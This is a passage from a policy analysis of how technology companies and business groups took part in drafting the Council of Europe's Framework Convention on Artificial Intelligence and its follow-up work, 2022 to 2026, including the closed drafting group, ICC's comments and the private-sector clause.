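A few companies' ideas can be traced into the committee's papers. The analysis mentions a European compensation fund, which it attributes to "one private sector respondent", and 3GPP as a model for cooperation. These are the clearest examples, and both almost certainly came from Huawei, a company outside the partnership. The drafters say in their introduction that they took the results of the consultation into account, but neither idea is in the final recommendations.

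Proving that companies had influence would take more evidence, such as a draft that changed after a company commented on it. Such drafts may exist, but CAHAI told the secretariat to pass its working groups' material to its successor committee and not to publish it, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged meeting report and list of decisions* (2021). The report names four civil society bodies and no companies among those who spoke after the vote, near the end of the last plenary. It doesn't record who spoke in the earlier sessions, when the committee went through the text.

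## Companies and the AI treaty, 2022 to 2026

CAHAI's unpublished drafts went to its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which began work in 2022 and had to negotiate the treaty. Companies could still attend CAI's plenaries, but governments soon moved the drafting into a group that excluded all observers, whether companies or civil society.

### Who came to CAI's meetings

The Council of Europe listed 24 partners for CAI's third plenary, held in Strasbourg and online in January 2023. Seven sent representatives: AT&T, ETNO, IBM, IEEE, Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and Telefónica. Google and Apple sent none, while Meta sent three and Microsoft two. Nine of the partners' ten representatives had job titles in policy or government affairs.

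The list also includes the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), under civil society and other private bodies, although the ICC had become a partner the year before. Thirteen other organisations in that group attended, so partners were still a minority of the observers.

Governments sent many more people. The United States, which is not a member of the Council of Europe, had 12 officials on the list. The European Commission had 13, including trainees, and France and Germany had three each.

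Companies' interest seems to have faded once the treaty was finished. At CAI's fourteenth plenary, in November 2025, IEEE was the only partner on the Council of Europe list, and its representative took part online. Eight civil society organisations attended, and the United States sent its apologies.

### The closed drafting group

ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, a report on the January 2023 plenary, gives the fullest account of how observers lost their place in the drafting. At the previous meeting, in September 2022, the United States had proposed a drafting group limited to potential parties to the treaty. Canada and the United Kingdom supported this, but the committee did not formally approve it. The minutes nevertheless presented it as approved, so delegations argued about it again in January.

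Several delegations, including Slovenia and Austria, at first echoed observers' calls to draw on outside expertise. The UK and the EU then suggested keeping the closed group, and the other countries all agreed. The news site Euractiv reported at the time that the United States wanted to keep countries' negotiating positions private.

Under the new procedure, the group would draft a few sections and send them to observers before the next plenary. Observers could respond in writing, and the plenary would discuss their comments. Companies such as Microsoft and civil society groups such as AlgorithmWatch could therefore comment on a text, but they could not watch governments negotiate it.

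When the treaty opened for signature in September 2024, the Council's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, credited the "open and inclusive approach" of its drafting, Irish Tech News reported. That description was generous, because governments had kept the main drafting to themselves, although observers attended the plenaries and CAI published a consolidated draft in 2023.

### What the International Chamber of Commerce wanted

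ICC (2023) commented on the consolidated draft that September. Its comments are the most detailed that any partner published on the draft. ICC represents businesses well beyond the technology industry. It welcomed the treaty and asked for changes, mostly to make it narrower or closer to existing rules. The table compares its main requests with the treaty that the Committee of Ministers adopted on 17 May 2024.

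| ICC's request | The final treaty |
|---|---|
| Align the definition of AI with those of the OECD and other bodies | Uses the OECD's definition, as updated in November 2023 |
| Require impact management only for high-risk systems | Requires risk management more generally, but lets measures vary with the severity and probability of harm |
| Remove references to decommissioning | Covers activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems, which arguably includes decommissioning |
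| Apply the UN's principles on business and human rights explicitly | Does not name them in its articles |
| Set out who is responsible for what, in the treaty or its explanatory note | Leaves the division of duties between developers and users to national law |

The definition of AI is the closest match, but the negotiating governments had good reasons to choose it without prompting from business. The EU was adopting a very similar one in its AI Act, and many of the governments belonged to the OECD.

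ICC also wanted the treaty to be compatible with the EU's AI Act and with the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Companies that operate in several countries would otherwise face conflicting rules. On responsibility, it argued that developers can deal with risks in a system's design, while the businesses that use the system are better placed to spot problems in a particular setting. Small firms often use models trained by others, so they may be unable to guarantee the quality of the data.

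ICC supported regulatory sandboxes but doubted they would always work for frontier systems, because suitable rules might not exist yet. It also warned that a duty to record how people use AI could lead to surveillance, and suggested recording only metadata. That would protect privacy but leave less evidence for someone trying to challenge a decision.

ICC complained that it could not comment properly on whether the treaty should apply to private companies. The published draft left out the governments' discussion of the question, and ICC could consult its members only on public drafts. This is fairly good evidence that the closed group kept out at least one large business association.

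The ICC offered wording in case the treaty covered companies. Under that wording, states would consider "a combination of mandatory and voluntary appropriate measures" to make businesses avoid and address harm to human rights.

### How the private-sector clause works

The treaty, usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, places obligations on states. A company feels its effects through national law. Article 3 sets out what a state must do:

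1. It must apply the treaty to AI activities of public authorities, and of private companies acting on their behalf. A contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry is therefore covered.
2. It must also address the risks from other private companies' AI activities, in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose.
3. For those other companies, it can either apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI or take "other appropriate measures". The chapters cover matters such as transparency, non-discrimination, remedies and risk management.
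4. It must declare which option it has chosen, either when it signs or when it ratifies. It can change the declaration later.

States cannot ignore the private sector, but the second option gives them a lot of freedom, because the treaty's explanatory report allows administrative and even voluntary measures.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the declarations made so far. Norway chose the first option when it signed in September 2024. For example, if a private bank there used AI to decide who gets a loan, in a way that could significantly affect people's rights, the government would have to make sure that affected customers could get relevant information and complain to a competent authority. This duty would begin once the treaty binds Norway.

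Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025, without specifying them. For a similar bank, Ukraine could use existing consumer law, guidance from a regulator or perhaps an industry code. It would still have to address the risks, but without applying each of the treaty's detailed obligations to the bank.

The EU declared in May 2026 that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies through its AI Act, and added that other EU laws might contribute. This is formally the first option. In practice the treaty probably changes little for companies in the EU, which must follow the AI Act anyway.

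The other 18 signatories have made no declaration on the private sector. They are not late, since they can wait until they ratify.

### The dispute over the clause

CAHAI had recommended a treaty that covered both public and private actors, and critics saw the clause as a retreat. In an open letter in January 2024, civil society organisations asked the negotiators to cover the two sectors equally. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group with observer status, also campaigned for the treaty to apply to companies. In April 2024 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty treated private actors differently and urged member states to apply it to them in full.

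Their case is fairly strong. Companies develop most of the AI systems that governments and the public use, and two states can ratify the same treaty while imposing very different duties on those companies. A state may also satisfy the clause with measures it would have taken anyway.

The main defence is that a stricter text would have driven away non-European governments, above all the United States. ICC made the related argument in its comments that the treaty needed wording acceptable to as many countries as possible if it was to have global influence.

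Five states from outside the Council of Europe have since signed the treaty: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Their signatures fit the defence of the flexible clause, but do not prove that these states would have refused a stricter treaty. None of the five has ratified, so the treaty does not yet bind them.

### Who pressed for flexibility

The evidence about governments is more direct than the evidence about companies. Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the United States wanted the treaty to leave out private companies unless a state chose to include them, and that the European Commission was preparing to resist. The final clause looks like a compromise, because it gives every state a duty concerning companies, as the Commission wanted, but lets each state choose a looser way of meeting it.

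Slovakia, like the United States, worried about burdens on business. At the January 2023 meeting, according to ICC's report, it argued that requiring HUDERIA, the Council's method for assessing AI risks, for private-sector systems would be problematic. CAI decided to keep HUDERIA outside the treaty. That suited the companies attending, which were worried about conflicts with the EU's AI Act, but CAHAI had already said the method need not be part of the treaty.

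ICC does not record any company asking for an exemption at that meeting, and it did not ask for one in its own comments. Its proposed phrase "mandatory and voluntary appropriate measures" resembles the second option in the final clause, but "appropriate measures" is a stock phrase in treaties, and governments were already discussing the question in private when ICC sent its text.

American technology companies may well have lobbied Washington for the position it took, which suited them. Microsoft had told CAHAI that it favoured binding law for the most serious risks, but this did not commit it to any particular treaty. Without records of contacts between the companies and the US delegation, it is hard to say whether the government was following their wishes, its own views on regulation, or both.

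### The partnership since 2022

On 4 March 2022, the Secretary General immediately ended the agreement with Sberbank, the partnership's only bank, after the Committee of Ministers suspended Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. The Secretary General did so even though the letters contained no suspension procedure. Moscow-based Kaspersky is still a partner, although it was not on CAI's January 2023 list.

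In June 2022 the Council of Europe expected the toy maker LEGO, the French defence and technology company Thales and ICC to join its Digital Partnership. LEGO and ICC joined that month. The Council's partnership page lists 27 partners, which do not include Thales, OpenAI or Anthropic. The partnership still consists mostly of the internet, telecommunications and software companies and associations that had joined by 2020.

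Under the 2022 version of the annex, the Committee of Ministers decides case by case which companies may take part in which bodies, so a letter is now a less certain way for a company to join committees.

On the same partnership page, the Council of Europe calls a "multilateral partnership" "pivotal" in shaping the AI treaty, but it gives no example of a change that a company brought about. The phrase may refer to cooperation among governments, companies and civil society, which would be easier to defend. If it means companies alone, the claim fits poorly with the attendance in January 2023 and with a drafting group that companies could not join.

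In October 2026 Microsoft signed a separate agreement in Strasbourg that went beyond its original letter of 2017 (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). The Council of Europe (2026) described it as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, appeared with Secretary General Alain Berset to mark the signing. The agreement came more than two years after the treaty was adopted, so it could not have affected the text, but it may give Microsoft a closer relationship with the Council than other partners have.

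### Companies' place in CDNET

The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over CAI's work in 2026. CDNET promotes the treaty and is developing HUDERIA further. Its mandate runs until the end of 2027 under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025).

CDNET admitted 34 organisations as observers around the time of its first meeting in April 2026. The Council of Europe's official list, *Civil Society*, includes ICC, IEEE and the Internet Society, all of which are partners, but no individual technology company. Companies might still attend in another capacity, since the list covers civil society observers and the Committee of Ministers can admit companies separately.

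Observers from CAI could join through a written procedure, and 24 did. New applicants needed a hearing and a decision by the committee. ICC, a former CAI observer, did not need a hearing. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), Türkiye objected to the International Network Against Cyber Hate, and the members could not agree on whether to refer the case to the Committee of Ministers. The network is not on the official list.

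HUDERIA is now probably a better opportunity for companies than the treaty text. According to the Council of Europe, CDNET adopted two parts of it in October 2026, on consulting affected people and on roles and responsibilities in AI projects. ICC had asked for more detail on responsibilities three years earlier, though there is no evidence that this led CDNET to take up the subject. At the April meeting, members had stressed that the method should be practical for small and medium-sized firms.

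The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* describes a separate event where participants discussed private-sector views on the method. In a speech to a business forum, the Council of Europe (2025) reported that companies wanted regular workshops, tools and practical guides. Such guidance is not binding, but it could influence what governments consider an adequate risk assessment.

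### The treaty's status in December 2026

The EU and 20 states, 15 of them members of the Council of Europe, have signed the treaty. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU has ratified it, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty is not yet in force. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so at least four more are needed. Moldova, Canada and Israel told CDNET in April that they were working to speed up their ratifications. Norway's commitment to apply the treaty to companies has no binding effect until enough states ratify it.
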